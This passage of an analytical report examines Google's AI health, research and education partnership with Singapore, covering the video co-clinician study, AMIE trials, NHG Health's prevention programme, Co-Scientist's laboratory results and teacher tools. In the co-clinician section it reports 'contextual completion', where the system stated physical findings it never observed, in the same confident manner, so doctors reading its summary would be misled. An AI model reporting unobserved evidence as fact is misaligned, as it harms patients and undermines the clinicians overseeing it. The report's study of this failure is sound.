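The co-clinician matched the physicians on triage but scored 13 to 22 points lower on everything else. Shah and colleagues call it "statistically non-inferior" in communication, despite a 17-point gap. With only 30 consultations each, the lack of a statistically significant difference is weak evidence that the two are equally good.

The Planner made a very large difference. Without it, the system scored lower overall than GPT-Realtime, held quicker consultations, and tended to leave most of the diagnostic work to in-person doctors. This supports dividing the work between two agents, at least with the models Google was using at the time.

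The comparison with GPT-Realtime is less informative about the wider market. OpenAI's model could not take in continuous video, so the researchers let it request still images from the call. They also used a version from August 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the best competing systems in late 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

### "Comparable or exceeding" in 68 of 140 areas

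Google DeepMind wrote in its announcement of the study that the co-clinician performed at a level "comparable to or exceeding" primary care physicians in 68 of 140 areas. Because that is nearly half, a reader might mistakenly conclude that the AI and the physicians were about even.

The 140 areas are the seven areas in the table, counted once for each of the 20 scenarios. The co-clinician scored higher than the physicians in 19, the same in 49 and lower in 72. It therefore matched or exceeded the physicians in 68 areas, counting wins and ties, while the physicians matched or exceeded it in 121, or 86%. In the 91 areas without a tie, the physicians scored higher 79% of the time.

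The scoring also made ties likely. In the shoulder case, triage was a single item worth two points, so two different consultations could easily receive the same mark. Each of the 140 comparisons is based on only one or two consultations per side, so an individual win or loss means little. The overall scores are a better guide, and the physicians scored clearly higher. DeepMind acknowledged this in the same post and concluded that such systems are currently best used to support doctors.

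### What the system could and could not do

The co-clinician did things that a text chatbot cannot. It watched a patient use an asthma inhaler, noticed that he held it too far from his mouth and had not shaken it, and coached him through the correct steps. It traced the supposed back pain to an injured shoulder. In another case it recognised small lesions on a patient's knuckles as a sign of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of the skin and muscles, and had the patient stand up from a chair to check for weakness.

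It also made mistakes that a physician would be unlikely to make. In the myasthenia case, it told the patient to "follow my finger", although it has no finger. It correctly sent the patient with unstable angina to the emergency room but would not name the tests that should come next. When a patient with pancreatitis pointed to his navel, it took the pain to be higher up. Its most serious omission was failing to ask properly about self-harm in the depression case.

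On a second, more general rating scale, the widest gap was in asking about past illnesses, where the co-clinician scored 39% and the physicians 92.5%. Those questions need no video or physical examination, so this weakness should be easier to correct than the others.

Shah and colleagues also identified an error they call "contextual completion". The system sometimes reported a physical finding that it had never observed, because that finding normally accompanies the suspected illness. In the pancreatitis case, for example, it inferred a particular kind of abdominal tenderness without asking the questions that would have confirmed it. The researchers consider this a new safety risk in video consultations.

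This kind of error is especially awkward for triadic care. Suppose a doctor receives a summary saying that pressing on the patient's abdomen caused pain. The doctor has no reason to doubt the finding because it fits the diagnosis, and would have to watch the recording to learn that the examination never took place. Nor could the doctor rely on the system's manner for a warning. The physicians in the study became less fluent when they were less sure of a condition, but the co-clinician sounded just as polished when it was leaving out important questions.

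The researchers recommend that future systems label each finding as observed, reported by the patient or inferred, and suggest linking conclusions to time-stamped evidence from the call. Both changes would let doctors check the system's work faster. Hospitals could reasonably insist on them before using any version of the video system with patients.

### What American simulations cannot show about Singapore

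The actors were doctors, who followed instructions for a physical examination precisely and probably described their symptoms in clinical terms. An 80-year-old on a video call from home might struggle to point the camera at the right place. All the consultations were in English, while many older Singaporeans are more comfortable in Mandarin, Malay, Tamil or a Chinese dialect. The study also had too few actors, from too narrow a range of backgrounds, to compare results by age, sex or culture.

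No patient in the study had a minor complaint that would have gone away by itself. This limits the strong result on triage, because the scenarios did not test how often the system would send healthy people to hospital. Unnecessary referrals would be costly for a health service that is trying to keep people out of hospitals. The correct answers also followed American practice, but common illnesses differ between countries. A doctor in Singapore has to consider dengue when a patient has a fever, for instance, which a doctor in Boston rarely has to do.

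The physicians in the study may also have performed better than doctors usually do. All three worked at leading academic hospitals and knew that researchers were comparing them with AI, and doctors tend to perform better when someone is watching. The co-clinician might therefore compare more favourably with an average doctor in everyday practice, although the study did not test it under those conditions either.

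Singapore's health minister, Ong Ye Kung, also has doubts about imported medical AI. In July 2026 he announced a Singapore Medical Foundation AI Model that will learn from local patients and medical practice. According to Tabla's *Healthcare AI model tailored to Singaporean patients being developed* (2026), it is meant to address a gap in most such healthcare models, which have been trained only on Western populations. That description probably does not fit Gemini, a general model with much broader training data, but the concern about local accuracy still applies. Ng's *Singapore to train AI models using local clinical data, medical guidelines* (2026) reports that the local models will also draw on Singapore's medical guidelines and start with conditions such as diabetes and eye diseases.

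### The test on written questions

In a separate test of the co-clinician's other use, answering doctors' questions, Google DeepMind and academic physicians prepared 98 realistic primary care questions. A panel of physicians decided in advance what a good answer to each question had to contain. They looked for errors of commission, where the AI gave incorrect information, and errors of omission, where it left out something critical.

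The co-clinician made no critical error in 97 of the 98 answers, outperforming two AI systems that physicians widely use. Physicians in blind comparisons also rated its answers above those of other AI tools, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with web search, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AI co-clinician beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests*.

One critical error in 98 answers is a good result, but the sample is small. Even if the questions were typical, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5%. If it were 1%, a hospital group whose doctors asked 1,000 questions a day would receive about ten answers with critical errors daily. Doctors would catch some of them. The test measured the quality of the answers, not whether doctors made better decisions after reading them.

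DeepMind also tested the system on RxQA, a set of medication questions on which even primary care physicians score modestly. The co-clinician outperformed other leading models, especially when it had to answer in its own words instead of choosing from a list. However, the questions come from US Food and Drug Administration data. Approved uses and recommended doses can differ between countries, so an answer that is correct in the US may need changing for Singapore.

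### AMIE and the trials with real patients

Google has a related medical system called AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer). It began as a text chatbot that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses, and it matched physicians in simulated text consultations. In August 2026, Palepu announced that AMIE could also conduct consultations by video (*AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities*, 2026).

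The August study appears to be a new experiment, though it sounds very much like the co-clinician study. Both systems use Gemini, Project Astra and more than one agent, both studies involved patient actors and primary care physicians, and Palepu was a lead author of the earlier paper. But clinical evaluators assessed AMIE, whereas the actors had scored the co-clinician. The actors in the August study also compared video with text chat and preferred video, while Shah and colleagues state that they made no comparison with text systems.

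Palepu reported that the evaluators judged AMIE "favorably" on history-taking, diagnosis, management and communication. His announcement contains no scores, so it does not show whether AMIE closed the gap that remained between the co-clinician and physicians. He also wrote that AMIE needs more research before doctors can use it responsibly in practice.

The trials with real patients have mostly involved text. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, March 2026) presents a study of AMIE at Beth Israel Deaconess in which patients chatted with the system before seeing their doctor. Google Research says the aim is to reduce the time doctors spend collecting a patient's history and to flag urgent symptoms early. A feasibility study of this kind can show that a clinic is able to use the system safely under supervision,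 but not that patients become healthier.

In October, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) announced the publication of a study of AMIE in a primary care clinic. This is probably the same trial after peer review. In the Beth Israel Deaconess work, real patients rated the chatbot's empathy considerably lower than actors had. The co-clinician's 72.5% for empathy, against 92.5% for the physicians, came from actors and may therefore be too high.

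Google and Included Health, an American provider of virtual care, have started a larger test, a nationwide randomised study in the United States. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes it as part of a phased approach. Random assignment should make it possible to separate the AI's effect from differences between patients. The results do not appear to be public yet, but they will probably be more informative for Singapore's hospitals than any of the simulations.

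### From "exploring" to testing in Singapore

In April, Google DeepMind listed Singapore among six countries where it was working towards trials of the co-clinician, along with the United States, India, Australia, New Zealand and the United Arab Emirates. In May it was still only "exploring a collaboration" with Singapore's public health clusters. Tech Edition's *Singapore tests wider AI deployment with Google across health, education and governance* describes a modest role for the AI, which would give doctors information from clinical guidelines and scientific literature.

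Google announced on 29 October 2026, at its first Google for Health Summit in Singapore, that DeepMind will test the co-clinician with the National University Health System, one of the country's three public health clusters. *Google to expand AI partnerships with public healthcare groups* (See, 2026) reports that the partners will judge the accuracy, safety and usefulness of the AI's answers against established clinical criteria. The tool will help doctors find guidelines and research and will answer their clinical questions, according to Now Finance's *【Google】為新加坡醫保系統引入前沿人工智能*.

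This is real progress on the weakest promise in the May release, but a much smaller step than the video demonstrations might suggest. The Singapore test concerns answers to doctors, so the relevant earlier evidence is the set of 98 written questions, where the AI did well, not the video study, where it fell behind. Starting with doctors is sensible because they can check a doubtful answer against the original guideline before it affects a patient.

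Reports of the announcement give no start date, number of doctors or plan to publish the results. If the evaluators use questions from Singapore's clinics and score the answers against Singapore's guidelines, they will learn something that the American studies could not show. They could also have some doctors answer the same questions without the AI, to see whether it helps and whether doctors accept its wrong answers too readily.

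### NHG Health's prevention programme

In the other project from the summit, Google Cloud is working with NHG Health, the public health cluster for central and northern Singapore, to predict and prevent illness across a population. The May release did not include it, though Google presented it as part of a deeper partnership with the country. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state in both the health and digital ministries, said the project would help move care out of hospitals and into communities and homes.

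Healthcare Today's *Singapore expands partnership with Google* (2026) describes the two parts of the Population Health Digital Transformation Programme. A predictive model will estimate which groups of residents are at greatest risk of chronic disease or frailty, and an AI health coach will use those estimates to advise residents. The coach will be part of NHG HealthBot, the cluster's chatbot, and will run on Gemini Enterprise for Customer Experience, a Google customer service platform.

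| Part | Data it uses | What it produces | Stated safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive model | NHG Health's population health database | Forecasts of health risks for small groups of residents | Records are de-identified |
| Predictive model | Google's data on climate, environment, searches and behaviour, by place and time | The same forecasts | Data are aggregated and not personally identifiable |
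| Health coach | The model's forecasts and residents' conversations | Advice on lifestyle and prevention | Conversations are anonymised before they help to refine the model |

The coach will start by encouraging people to attend health screening and helping older people avoid frailty. For example, if the model finds a high risk of frailty among older residents of a neighbourhood where few people walk much in hot weather, the coach could suggest indoor strength exercises and tell them where to get a check-up. Their replies might show that many do not know where the nearest exercise class is, and the programme could use that information too.

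A forecast for a group, such as a neighbourhood, does not show which of its members will become ill. To give personal advice, the coach will have to ask residents about themselves or use their individual records. Joe Sim, NHG Health's group chief executive, spoke of wanting to "understand the individual residents behind the data". It is not clear from his statement how the programme will get from de-identified group forecasts to individual residents.

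Feedback from conversations could also bias the model. People who chat with a health bot are likely to be younger, healthier or more comfortable with technology than those who do not. If the model learns mostly from them, it may become better at advising people who need little help and miss the frail residents NHG Health is building it for. Nurses and community workers would still need to reach those residents in other ways.

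Screening is at least a good first task, because NHG Health can measure the result. It could offer the coach to some neighbourhoods before others and compare how many residents attend screening. Frailty develops over years, so evidence on it will take much longer. Neither partner appears to have published a target for either task.

The coach's advice will need its own quality checks. *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* (Diaz, 2026) reports on a *Nature* study of a different Google agent for personal health. That agent did better than Gemini alone, but 17% of its summaries had safety gaps. The NHG Health coach has narrower tasks and may well be safer. But a doctor will not normally read its messages before residents do, so the protection that triadic care is supposed to provide will be weaker.

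The programme builds on earlier links between Google and the public health system. Tech Edition (2025) reported a memorandum under which Google Cloud's tools would improve HEALIX, a data platform for public healthcare, and more than 300 data staff would receive training. NHG Health and Synapxe, the national health technology agency, had also begun to test an AI tool for assessing sarcopenia, the loss of muscle with age. Sarcopenia is a major cause of frailty, so NHG Health already has some relevant experience.

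### Health records and search data

Combining medical records with signals from people's searches and behaviour raises a privacy concern. People tell a search engine things they have not told their doctor or family. Someone who looks up memory loss does not expect the search to influence a hospital group's plans, even if it is only counted in a neighbourhood total.

The stated safeguards address the most direct privacy risk. NHG Health's records will be de-identified, which normally means removing names, identity numbers and similar details. Google's signals will describe places and periods rather than people. If the partners keep to this design, nobody should be able to look up a named patient's searches, and Google should not receive a named patient's records through the model.

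Even after de-identification, a combination of ordinary details can still point to one person. For example, a particular block of flats may have only one 90-year-old man with diabetes. The model's forecasts are supposed to be "granular", and smaller groups make advice more relevant but also make individuals easier to recognise. Conversations are even harder to anonymise, because a resident might mention a daughter's name, a workplace or a rare illness while asking about exercise.

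The public descriptions leave out several details that would help residents to judge the risk:

- the smallest group for which the model may produce a forecast
- whether residents can keep their records or conversations out of the programme
- how long the partners will store the conversations
- whether Google may use any of the data to improve its other products
- whether an independent expert will try to re-identify people before the programme begins

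Singapore's general rules on suppliers' access to citizens' data may settle some of these points, but NHG Health could still address them directly. They will matter more if the coach joins national health platforms, which the partners describe as a longer-term aspiration, because a programme for one region would then have data on a much larger part of the population.

### The research hub and MedGemma

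Google also announced at the summit that Google Research, a separate division from DeepMind, would open a research hub in Singapore. The hub's two stated purposes are to make AI models more efficient and to develop local scientific talent, a broader remit than that of the medical research centre some reports described. It will start with a local team of scientists and software engineers, whose size Google did not announce, and will work with the National University of Singapore and Nanyang Technological University.

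The health work will expand Google Research's existing projects in Singapore, which include the use of MedGemma in frontline care. MedGemma is a family of medical AI models that Google publishes for others to download and adapt. A hospital can run one of these models on its own computers and train it further on local cases, so patients' data need not go to Google. The hospital can also keep using its version if Google changes its plans.

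These are considerable advantages over the co-clinician, which is not open. Shah and colleagues decided against releasing its code or instructions, partly because of the danger of unsupervised medical use. MedGemma requires more work from a hospital, whose own staff have to adapt, test and maintain it, but that work may well be worthwhile for narrow tasks with sensitive data. Ben King, Google's head in Singapore, hopes to take health technology developed there to other countries, and tools built on an open model would be the easiest for hospitals elsewhere to examine before adopting them.

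## AI for the public good in research and disability: Co-Scientist and a running assistant

The partnership's research projects depend on Co-Scientist, Google's system for generating hypotheses. Laboratories have confirmed some of its proposals in human cells, but the published tests are still far from trials in patients. The disability project, a running assistant for blind and low-vision athletes, is at an earlier stage, and Google does not appear to have published any trial results for it.

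### How Co-Scientist produces a hypothesis

Google shared its first research on Co-Scientist in 2025. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) gave a fuller account in *Nature* on 19 May 2026, the day before the Singapore announcement.

A scientist starts by typing a research goal in ordinary language, with any limits that matter, such as a list of drugs to choose from. A supervisor agent then divides the work among six other agents, whose roles appear in Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026):

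1. The Generation agent draws on the scientific literature to propose hypotheses. A Proximity agent groups similar ones, so that the search does not keep returning to the same idea.
2. The Reflection agent reviews each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty, much as a journal's reviewer would.
3. The Ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs and simulates a scientific debate to pick each winner. The results feed into Elo ratings, a scoring method best known from chess, in which beating a strong opponent earns more points than beating a weak one.
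4. The Evolution agent combines and rewrites the leading hypotheses, and the new versions enter the tournament.
5. The Meta-review agent looks for patterns in the wins and losses, passes them back to the other agents and writes the final proposal.

The scientist can comment or add ideas along the way, and people still have to run the experiments. Most of the computing goes into checking hypotheses rather than inventing them. Gottweis and colleagues found that web search was especially important for the Reflection agent because searching kept out ideas that seemed new but were implausible.

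Co-Scientist's developers tested whether more computing time produces better ideas. Across 203 research goals, mostly in biomedicine, the Elo ratings of the best hypotheses kept rising as the system worked. The system's own agents set these ratings by comparing hypotheses in debates and picking the winners, so a rising rating may mean that the later ideas are better science, or only that they are more likely to win these debates.

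In a more independent evaluation, biomedical researchers ranked the output of four AI systems from 1 (best) to 4 (worst) on 11 problems they had written themselves. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, a narrow lead given that the average across all four systems was 2.5. The other three systems were models from around the start of 2025. The researchers rated Co-Scientist's ideas 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. Gottweis and colleagues caution that the evaluation was too small for reliable conclusions, so the laboratory tests are more informative.

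### Leukaemia drugs

The largest set of tests concerned acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. The researchers looked for existing drugs that might treat it, because doctors already know a good deal about their safety. Oncologists reviewed Co-Scientist's 30 top-ranked candidates and chose five for the laboratory. Three reduced the survival of leukaemia cells. The most potent was binimetinib, a melanoma drug, which worked at very low concentrations in three of the four leukaemia cell lines but needed a much higher concentration in the non-leukaemia control cells.

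Some of these drugs already had laboratory evidence, so the team set Co-Scientist the harder task of finding drugs with no earlier evidence against this leukaemia, without expert feedback while it worked. Experts then picked three of the suggestions to test. Two had little effect. The third, KIRA6, gave the results below. A lower number means that less of the drug was needed to inhibit the cells by half.

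| Cell line | Type | KIRA6 concentration for half inhibition (nanomolar) |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | Leukaemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1 | Leukaemia | 144 |
| TK6 | Non-leukaemia control | 180 |
| HL-60 | Leukaemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13 | Leukaemia | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold difference in sensitivity between KG-1a and the control cells, which suggests that a dose could kill KG-1a cells without badly harming the controls. But two of the leukaemia lines were less sensitive than the control, so a dose strong enough for them would probably do more damage to healthy cells. KIRA6 is therefore at best a lead for some forms of the disease. Results also varied for the seven drug combinations proposed by Co-Scientist that the team tested. The drugs mostly reinforced each other in MOLM-13 cells, but some worked against each other in KG-1a cells.

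Binimetinib shows how far a laboratory result can be from a treatment. Oncologists thought the drug could plausibly treat leukaemia, and cells responded to it in the laboratory. But in an earlier phase II trial, the drug on its own had done little for patients with a particular mutation whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead. In a later analysis, the system recommended it for frail patients who had already had many treatments, because it interacts less with common antifungal drugs. Those patients seem similar to the ones in the earlier trial. Only a new trial could show whether either suggestion is right.

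A drug can also fail because too little of it reaches the cancer, it harms other organs, or the body's own tissue protects the tumour. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), a paper on what such evidence can support, therefore limits the claim to candidates that received "in vitro support in expert-guided settings". In vitro means outside the body. The expert guidance matters just as much, because the oncologists discarded 25 of the first 30 candidates and so deserve some of the credit for the successes.

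### Liver fibrosis and the objection about novelty

In *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) used Co-Scientist to look for treatments for liver scarring, which causes about a million deaths a year. The Stanford team grew organoids, tiny pieces of liver-like tissue, from human stem cells. They then added a protein that triggers scarring and measured how much each drug reduced the scarring.

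According to PsyPost's *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, the team gave Co-Scientist a single prompt about epigenetic changes, which affect gene activity without altering the DNA sequence. Co-Scientist proposed three proteins or groups of proteins for drugs to block. For comparison, Gary Peltz, one of the researchers, chose two others from the literature.

| Target | Chosen by | Result in organoids |
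|---|---|---|
| HDAC | Co-Scientist | The cancer drug vorinostat reduced scarring without toxicity |
| BRD4 | Co-Scientist | All three drugs reduced scarring without toxicity |
| DNMT1 | Co-Scientist | No reduction, and the drug was toxic |
| EZH2 | Peltz | No reduction |
| SMARCA2/4 | Peltz | No reduction |

Co-Scientist did better than the scientist, but on only five targets. If two of the five were bound to work, both would land in Co-Scientist's group by chance three times in ten. The researchers also added the drugs at the same time as the protein that causes scarring. The experiment therefore tested whether the drugs prevent new scars, but many patients already have scars when they first see a doctor.

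Reports of the study often cite a 91% effect for vorinostat. The drug reduced changes in the packaging of DNA inside the cells by 91%, which does not mean that 91% of the scarring disappeared.

Vorinostat was also not a new idea for this disease. *Histone Deacetylase (HDAC) Inhibitors as a Novel Therapeutic Option*, a review article, describes a 2021 study in which Özel and colleagues tested vorinostat on a type of human liver cell involved in scarring. The drug made the cells less mobile and reduced the activity of genes for collagen, the main material in scars. A sceptic can fairly say that Co-Scientist found an existing idea rather than creating one.

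Google DeepMind (2026) has answered this in part by pointing out that one of the successful drugs had appeared in only "a handful of papers" on liver fibrosis, and that Peltz's own choices failed. The second point is stronger. Blocking EZH2 also had published support, since it had reduced liver scarring in two mouse models, but the EZH2 drug the team tested did not reduce scarring in the organoids. The literature contains far more plausible targets than any laboratory can test, so a tool that picks well among them would be valuable even if it never proposed an original one. But Gottweis and colleagues' description of the system's hypotheses as "demonstrably novel" is too strong for vorinostat.

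### A question with an unpublished answer

The bacterial test avoided this problem, at least in part. Certain pieces of DNA that can carry antibiotic-resistance genes appear in many species of bacteria, and researchers at Imperial College London had spent years finding out how they spread. The researchers found that these pieces use the tails of different viruses to get into new hosts. Co-Scientist took two days to produce the same explanation and ranked it first.

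The team had held back its results while a patent was pending, so Co-Scientist could not have read them, according to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025). Gottweis, Penades and colleagues chose a solved problem because it can take decades to find out whether a new hypothesis is right, they explain in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (2025).

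This is the most impressive of the three results, though it comes from a single question, and the people who wrote the question already knew that it had a good answer. Earlier papers may also have contained useful clues. Comparing two days with several years is also a little unfair to the scientists, whose years included the experiments that showed the explanation was true.

All three tests come from biology. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes the hypotheses as "largely straightforward", of the kind "this drug will work for that". The published tests used Gemini 2.0, and Gottweis and colleagues expect newer models to do better. That seems likely, but researchers would still need to run experiments.

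### What Singapore's researchers get

Singapore has two separate projects with Google in this area. In the first, Google DeepMind is working with the National Research Foundation, which funds research for the government, to teach local scientists to use AI agents. One of the tools is Hypothesis Generation, an experimental product built on Co-Scientist. Individual researchers can register for it through Google's website, so for most scientists in Singapore the partnership adds training rather than access to the tool.

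Good training could make a difference because experts chose the question in each published test and, in the drug tests, also rejected weak suggestions. A young researcher who accepts the top-ranked idea without checking whether someone has already tried it could waste months. The May announcements did not include the number of researchers, the length of the courses or any plan to measure what participants do with the tools afterwards.

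The second project is with A*STAR, the public research agency. Its staff are due to get tools on Google Cloud for generating hypotheses and analysing data. Google had already previewed a version of Co-Scientist built for organisations with the drug company Daiichi Sankyo, Bayer's crop science division and the US national laboratories. A*STAR's work with Google covers materials as well as life sciences, but there is much less published evidence that Co-Scientist helps with materials research.

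A*STAR may also be able to make up for one of Co-Scientist's weaknesses. The system relies on open-access papers, so it misses research behind paywalls and most failed experiments, which scientists rarely publish. A*STAR presumably has many records of failed experiments. If its staff can search those records with the new tools, they may avoid repeating the same experiments.

### The "governed environment"

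MDDI and Google both promise that A*STAR's researchers will analyse data in a "governed environment" that safeguards intellectual property. Neither defines the term, which normally means a computing system where an organisation decides who can open which data, records what they do with it and controls what leaves the system.

A research agency mainly needs to protect unpublished results, confidential data from companies and ideas it may want to patent. An invention generally has to be new when its owner applies for a patent, so an early leak can destroy its commercial value. The Imperial team kept its findings secret for this reason. A*STAR's scientists would risk a similar leak if they typed an unpublished discovery into a public chatbot whose owner could keep the text or train on it.

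The environment should also help establish who came up with each idea. Suppose Co-Scientist proposes a combination of two drugs, and an A*STAR chemist changes one of them and shows that the new pair works. Patent offices generally require a human inventor, so A*STAR would need a record of the chemist's contribution. Google and A*STAR have not published terms on who owns the system's suggestions or whether Google may learn from the questions researchers ask. The questions alone can be sensitive, because a competitor could use them to work out what a laboratory is studying.

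After testing whether Co-Scientist could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, Google DeepMind added filters that flag unethical research goals and limit unsafe information. These filters may sometimes affect legitimate research on dangerous infections, so A*STAR will need a way to get such work approved.

### Where the S$3.3 billion comes from

Google DeepMind gave no source in May for its estimate that faster research could be worth S$3.3 billion by 2040. The number matches an estimate in *Shaping Singapore's AI era*, by the research consultancy Public First. Public First produced it for a series of reports with Google, some of which also estimate the value of Google's own products. Google commissioned an earlier report on Singapore under the same name, according to SecurityBrief Asia's *Singapore could gain SGD $53 billion from AI productivity by 2080*.

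The calculation, which Public First's *Singapore Economic Opportunity Report 2026 Methodology Note* (2026) outlines, has four main steps:

1. Public First took a US database of about 800 occupations and used a language model to judge which work activities AI could automate or assist. From this it estimated how much more productive research staff could become.
2. It applied the gain to worldwide research spending, which it assumed would grow by 2.5% a year after inflation. It counted only the 60% of spending that goes on wages.
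3. It assumed that extra research takes five years to produce economic value, and that the resulting knowledge then loses 13.7% of its value each year.
4. It divided the gains among countries according to their research workforces. Each country keeps between 50% and 75% of the value of its own research, depending on how open it is to trade, and also benefits from research done abroad.

The figures in this example are hypothetical. If AI made researchers 20% more productive, research output would rise by 12%, because only 60% of spending is on wages. Extra research in 2030 would start to pay off in 2035 and lose about half its value by 2040. Research after 2035 would come too late to count.

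Several of these assumptions are cautious, and it is reasonable to include a five-year delay and to assume that old knowledge becomes less useful. However, Public First did not publish the most important number, which is how much more productive it expects AI to make researchers. It also gave no range around the S$3.3 billion and did not make clear whether this is the value for the year 2040 or the total up to then. Without those details, outsiders cannot reproduce the estimate or tell how sensitive it is to its assumptions.

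The first step is the weakest, because a language model's assessment that AI could help with a task is not evidence that the work gets done faster, and US job descriptions may not fit a laboratory in Singapore. Public First also suggests that scientists could explore twice as many plausible hypotheses each year, but drug research often has no shortage of ideas. Gottweis and colleagues tested only a few of Co-Scientist's suggestions because experiments are slow and expensive. If laboratories cannot run more experiments, many of the additional hypotheses will remain untested.

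The estimate could also be too low, for instance if AI and robots speed up the experiments as well as the thinking. Even so, S$3.3 billion is modest, at less than 0.5% of Singapore's current annual GDP. By comparison, Public First estimates that wider AI use in small and medium-sized companies could bring gains of S$20 billion by 2035.

### The running assistant

Blind runners usually hold a tether with a sighted guide, who has to be free at the same time and able to keep up. Google DeepMind is developing an assistant that would let them run alone. Google's *Running Guide agent* describes a phone worn on the chest that monitors the path and guides the runner by sound.

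The phone runs two AI models at once without an internet connection. A small, fast one identifies where the runner can go. It steers the runner with ticking sounds from the left or right, and tells them to stop in an emergency. The other is a version of Gemma 4, one of Google's open models. It interprets the scene in more detail and warns of nearby runners, obstacles and upcoming curves. Because it is slower, it processes only frames in which something important, such as the surface of the path, seems to have changed. Spoken messages have three levels of urgency: "danger", "warning" and "notice".

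Google describes the fast model as having "ultra-low latency", meaning almost no delay, but has not given a figure. *Project Guideline* (Yang, 2021) gives some idea of the speed needed. It describes an earlier phone app that kept blind runners on a painted line and had to process at least 15 images a second. A runner moving at 10 kilometres an hour covers about 19 centimetres between images. With a half-second delay, the runner would cover almost a metre and a half, which is too far if someone has just stepped onto the path.

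The earlier app processed more than 20 images a second on the phones of the time and succeeded on 99.5% of the images, which leaves about one failure every ten seconds. A single failure does little harm if the app smooths its directions over several images, but a run of failures could send the runner off course. The app also had a much easier task than the new assistant, as it only had to tell a bright line from everything else, and fallen leaves still caused errors until Google trained it on artificial pictures of leaves. The new assistant has to recognise a path with no line, along with bicycles, dogs, kerbs and other people.

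Thomas Panek, who is blind and headed the charity Guiding Eyes for the Blind, used the earlier app to run five kilometres in New York's Central Park without help. Google's *How Project Guideline helped me run a half marathon independently* is a visually impaired athlete's account of testing the technology with the goal of running the Stockholm Half Marathon. Each demonstration involved one determined runner, and they show that the basic idea can work on a prepared course.

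SG Enable, the disability agency, is connecting Google's engineers with blind and low-vision runners, who will try the assistant in real conditions and suggest changes. Google has not announced how many runners will take part, where they will run or what would count as success. The most useful results would be how many obstacles the assistant misses per kilometre, how often it tells people to stop for no reason, and how often a sighted companion has to step in. The tests should include heavy rain and running after dark, since many people in Singapore run at night to avoid the heat.

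The runners' opinions will matter as much as the error rates. Some may prefer a human guide for the company, or want the assistant only on a familiar track. Constant ticking could also drown out the footsteps and traffic that blind people listen for. Google is working on a version for smart glasses, which would give the camera a wider and steadier view. But changing the camera could also change the errors, so the glasses would need their own tests before anyone runs with them alone.

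## Workforce readiness: teachers, jobseekers and students

The partnership's second aim is to prepare people in Singapore to work with AI. A programme can give people access to an AI tool, teach them to use it well, or help them do better work or find a better job. Google and its public partners have made the most progress on access. They have trained tens of thousands of people but have published very little about what those people can now do. The only job-placement figure that appears to be public dates from when Google's main training programme was about a fifth of its present size.

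### Google's AI tools for teachers

Google Workspace for Education is a set of email, document and classroom programs for schools. By May 2026, Google had switched on the programs' AI features for all educators from primary schools to junior colleges, which prepare students for university. Singapore had 29,605 teachers at these levels in 2024, according to *All primary, secondary and JC teachers to complete compulsory AI modules* (Tushara, 2026).

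The tools, Gemini for Education, include a version of the Gemini chatbot for schools. Google has also built Gemini into Classroom, the program teachers use to set and collect work. Gemini in Classroom has more than 30 functions for planning lessons and adapting them to different pupils, according to Google's *New Gemini tools for students and educators*. It can, for example, write vocabulary lists with definitions and example sentences, or draft a rubric, the list of criteria a teacher uses to mark an assignment.

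Google offers Gemini in Classroom free with every edition of Workspace for Education, so Singapore's schools could probably have used it without a national agreement. Neither Google nor the Ministry of Education appears to have published how many teachers use the tools, or how often.

### Pupils' use and their data

Pupils mainly use other AI tools, which the Ministry of Education provides through its online platform, the Singapore Student Learning Space. The ministry's *AI usage in schools* (2026) sets out rules by age. In the first three years of primary school, pupils learn what AI is, but schools don't set work that requires them to use it. From Primary 4, at about age ten, they may use AI tools designed for education while a teacher supervises. Secondary pupils have their own devices and gradually start to use AI independently.

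In a Primary 4 English lesson, for example, pupils can use the ministry's AI Learning Assistant to improve a composition. The teacher provides the prompts, and the assistant comments on each pupil's draft. If a pupil asks for a finished answer or changes the subject, it steers the pupil back to the task. Education Minister Desmond Lee told parliament that he and his colleagues had tested this by asking it about canteen food.

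The ministry has since stressed restraint. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Schools guide students to use AI purposefully for learning* (2026), it described learning for younger children as "print-first" and said that teachers may withhold AI so that pupils have to struggle with a problem themselves.

Google's age limits are looser than the ministry's. Since 10 August 2026, Google has offered Gemini in Classroom to pupils of all ages if their school's administrators allow it. The May agreement covers only educators, so teachers can use Google's tools while the ministry keeps its stricter rules for pupils.

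The ministry anonymises data from pupils' use of its own AI tools, and the data are not used to train the outside models behind them. For commercial products, schools have to check that nobody enters information that could identify a pupil. This can be hard because a teacher who wants feedback on a pupil's essay can delete the name, but the essay may still describe the pupil's family or illness.

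A general Google policy covers part of this risk. In an announcement about schools in Missouri, Google wrote that conversations in Gemini for Education are private and that it does not train its AI models on them. The company has not published the terms for Singapore's schools.

### Training for teachers

Google DeepMind gave no numbers or dates for the teacher training it promised in May. The ministry's own plan is much more specific. In August it launched a roadmap for AI literacy that requires every teacher from primary school to junior college to complete three online modules:

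- The first covers the basics of AI, including ethics and safety. Teachers have to finish it by the end of 2026.
- The other two cover suitable uses at different ages, the effect of AI on pupils' thinking, and ways to deepen learning with it. Teachers have until the end of 2027.

Each module takes 30 to 45 minutes, so the compulsory training takes about two hours. That is enough time to explain the rules, but not to teach anyone to design lessons well with AI. Teachers will have to learn most of that from practice, workshops and colleagues who have already tried it. The ministry also plans to offer advanced courses for particular subjects from 2027.

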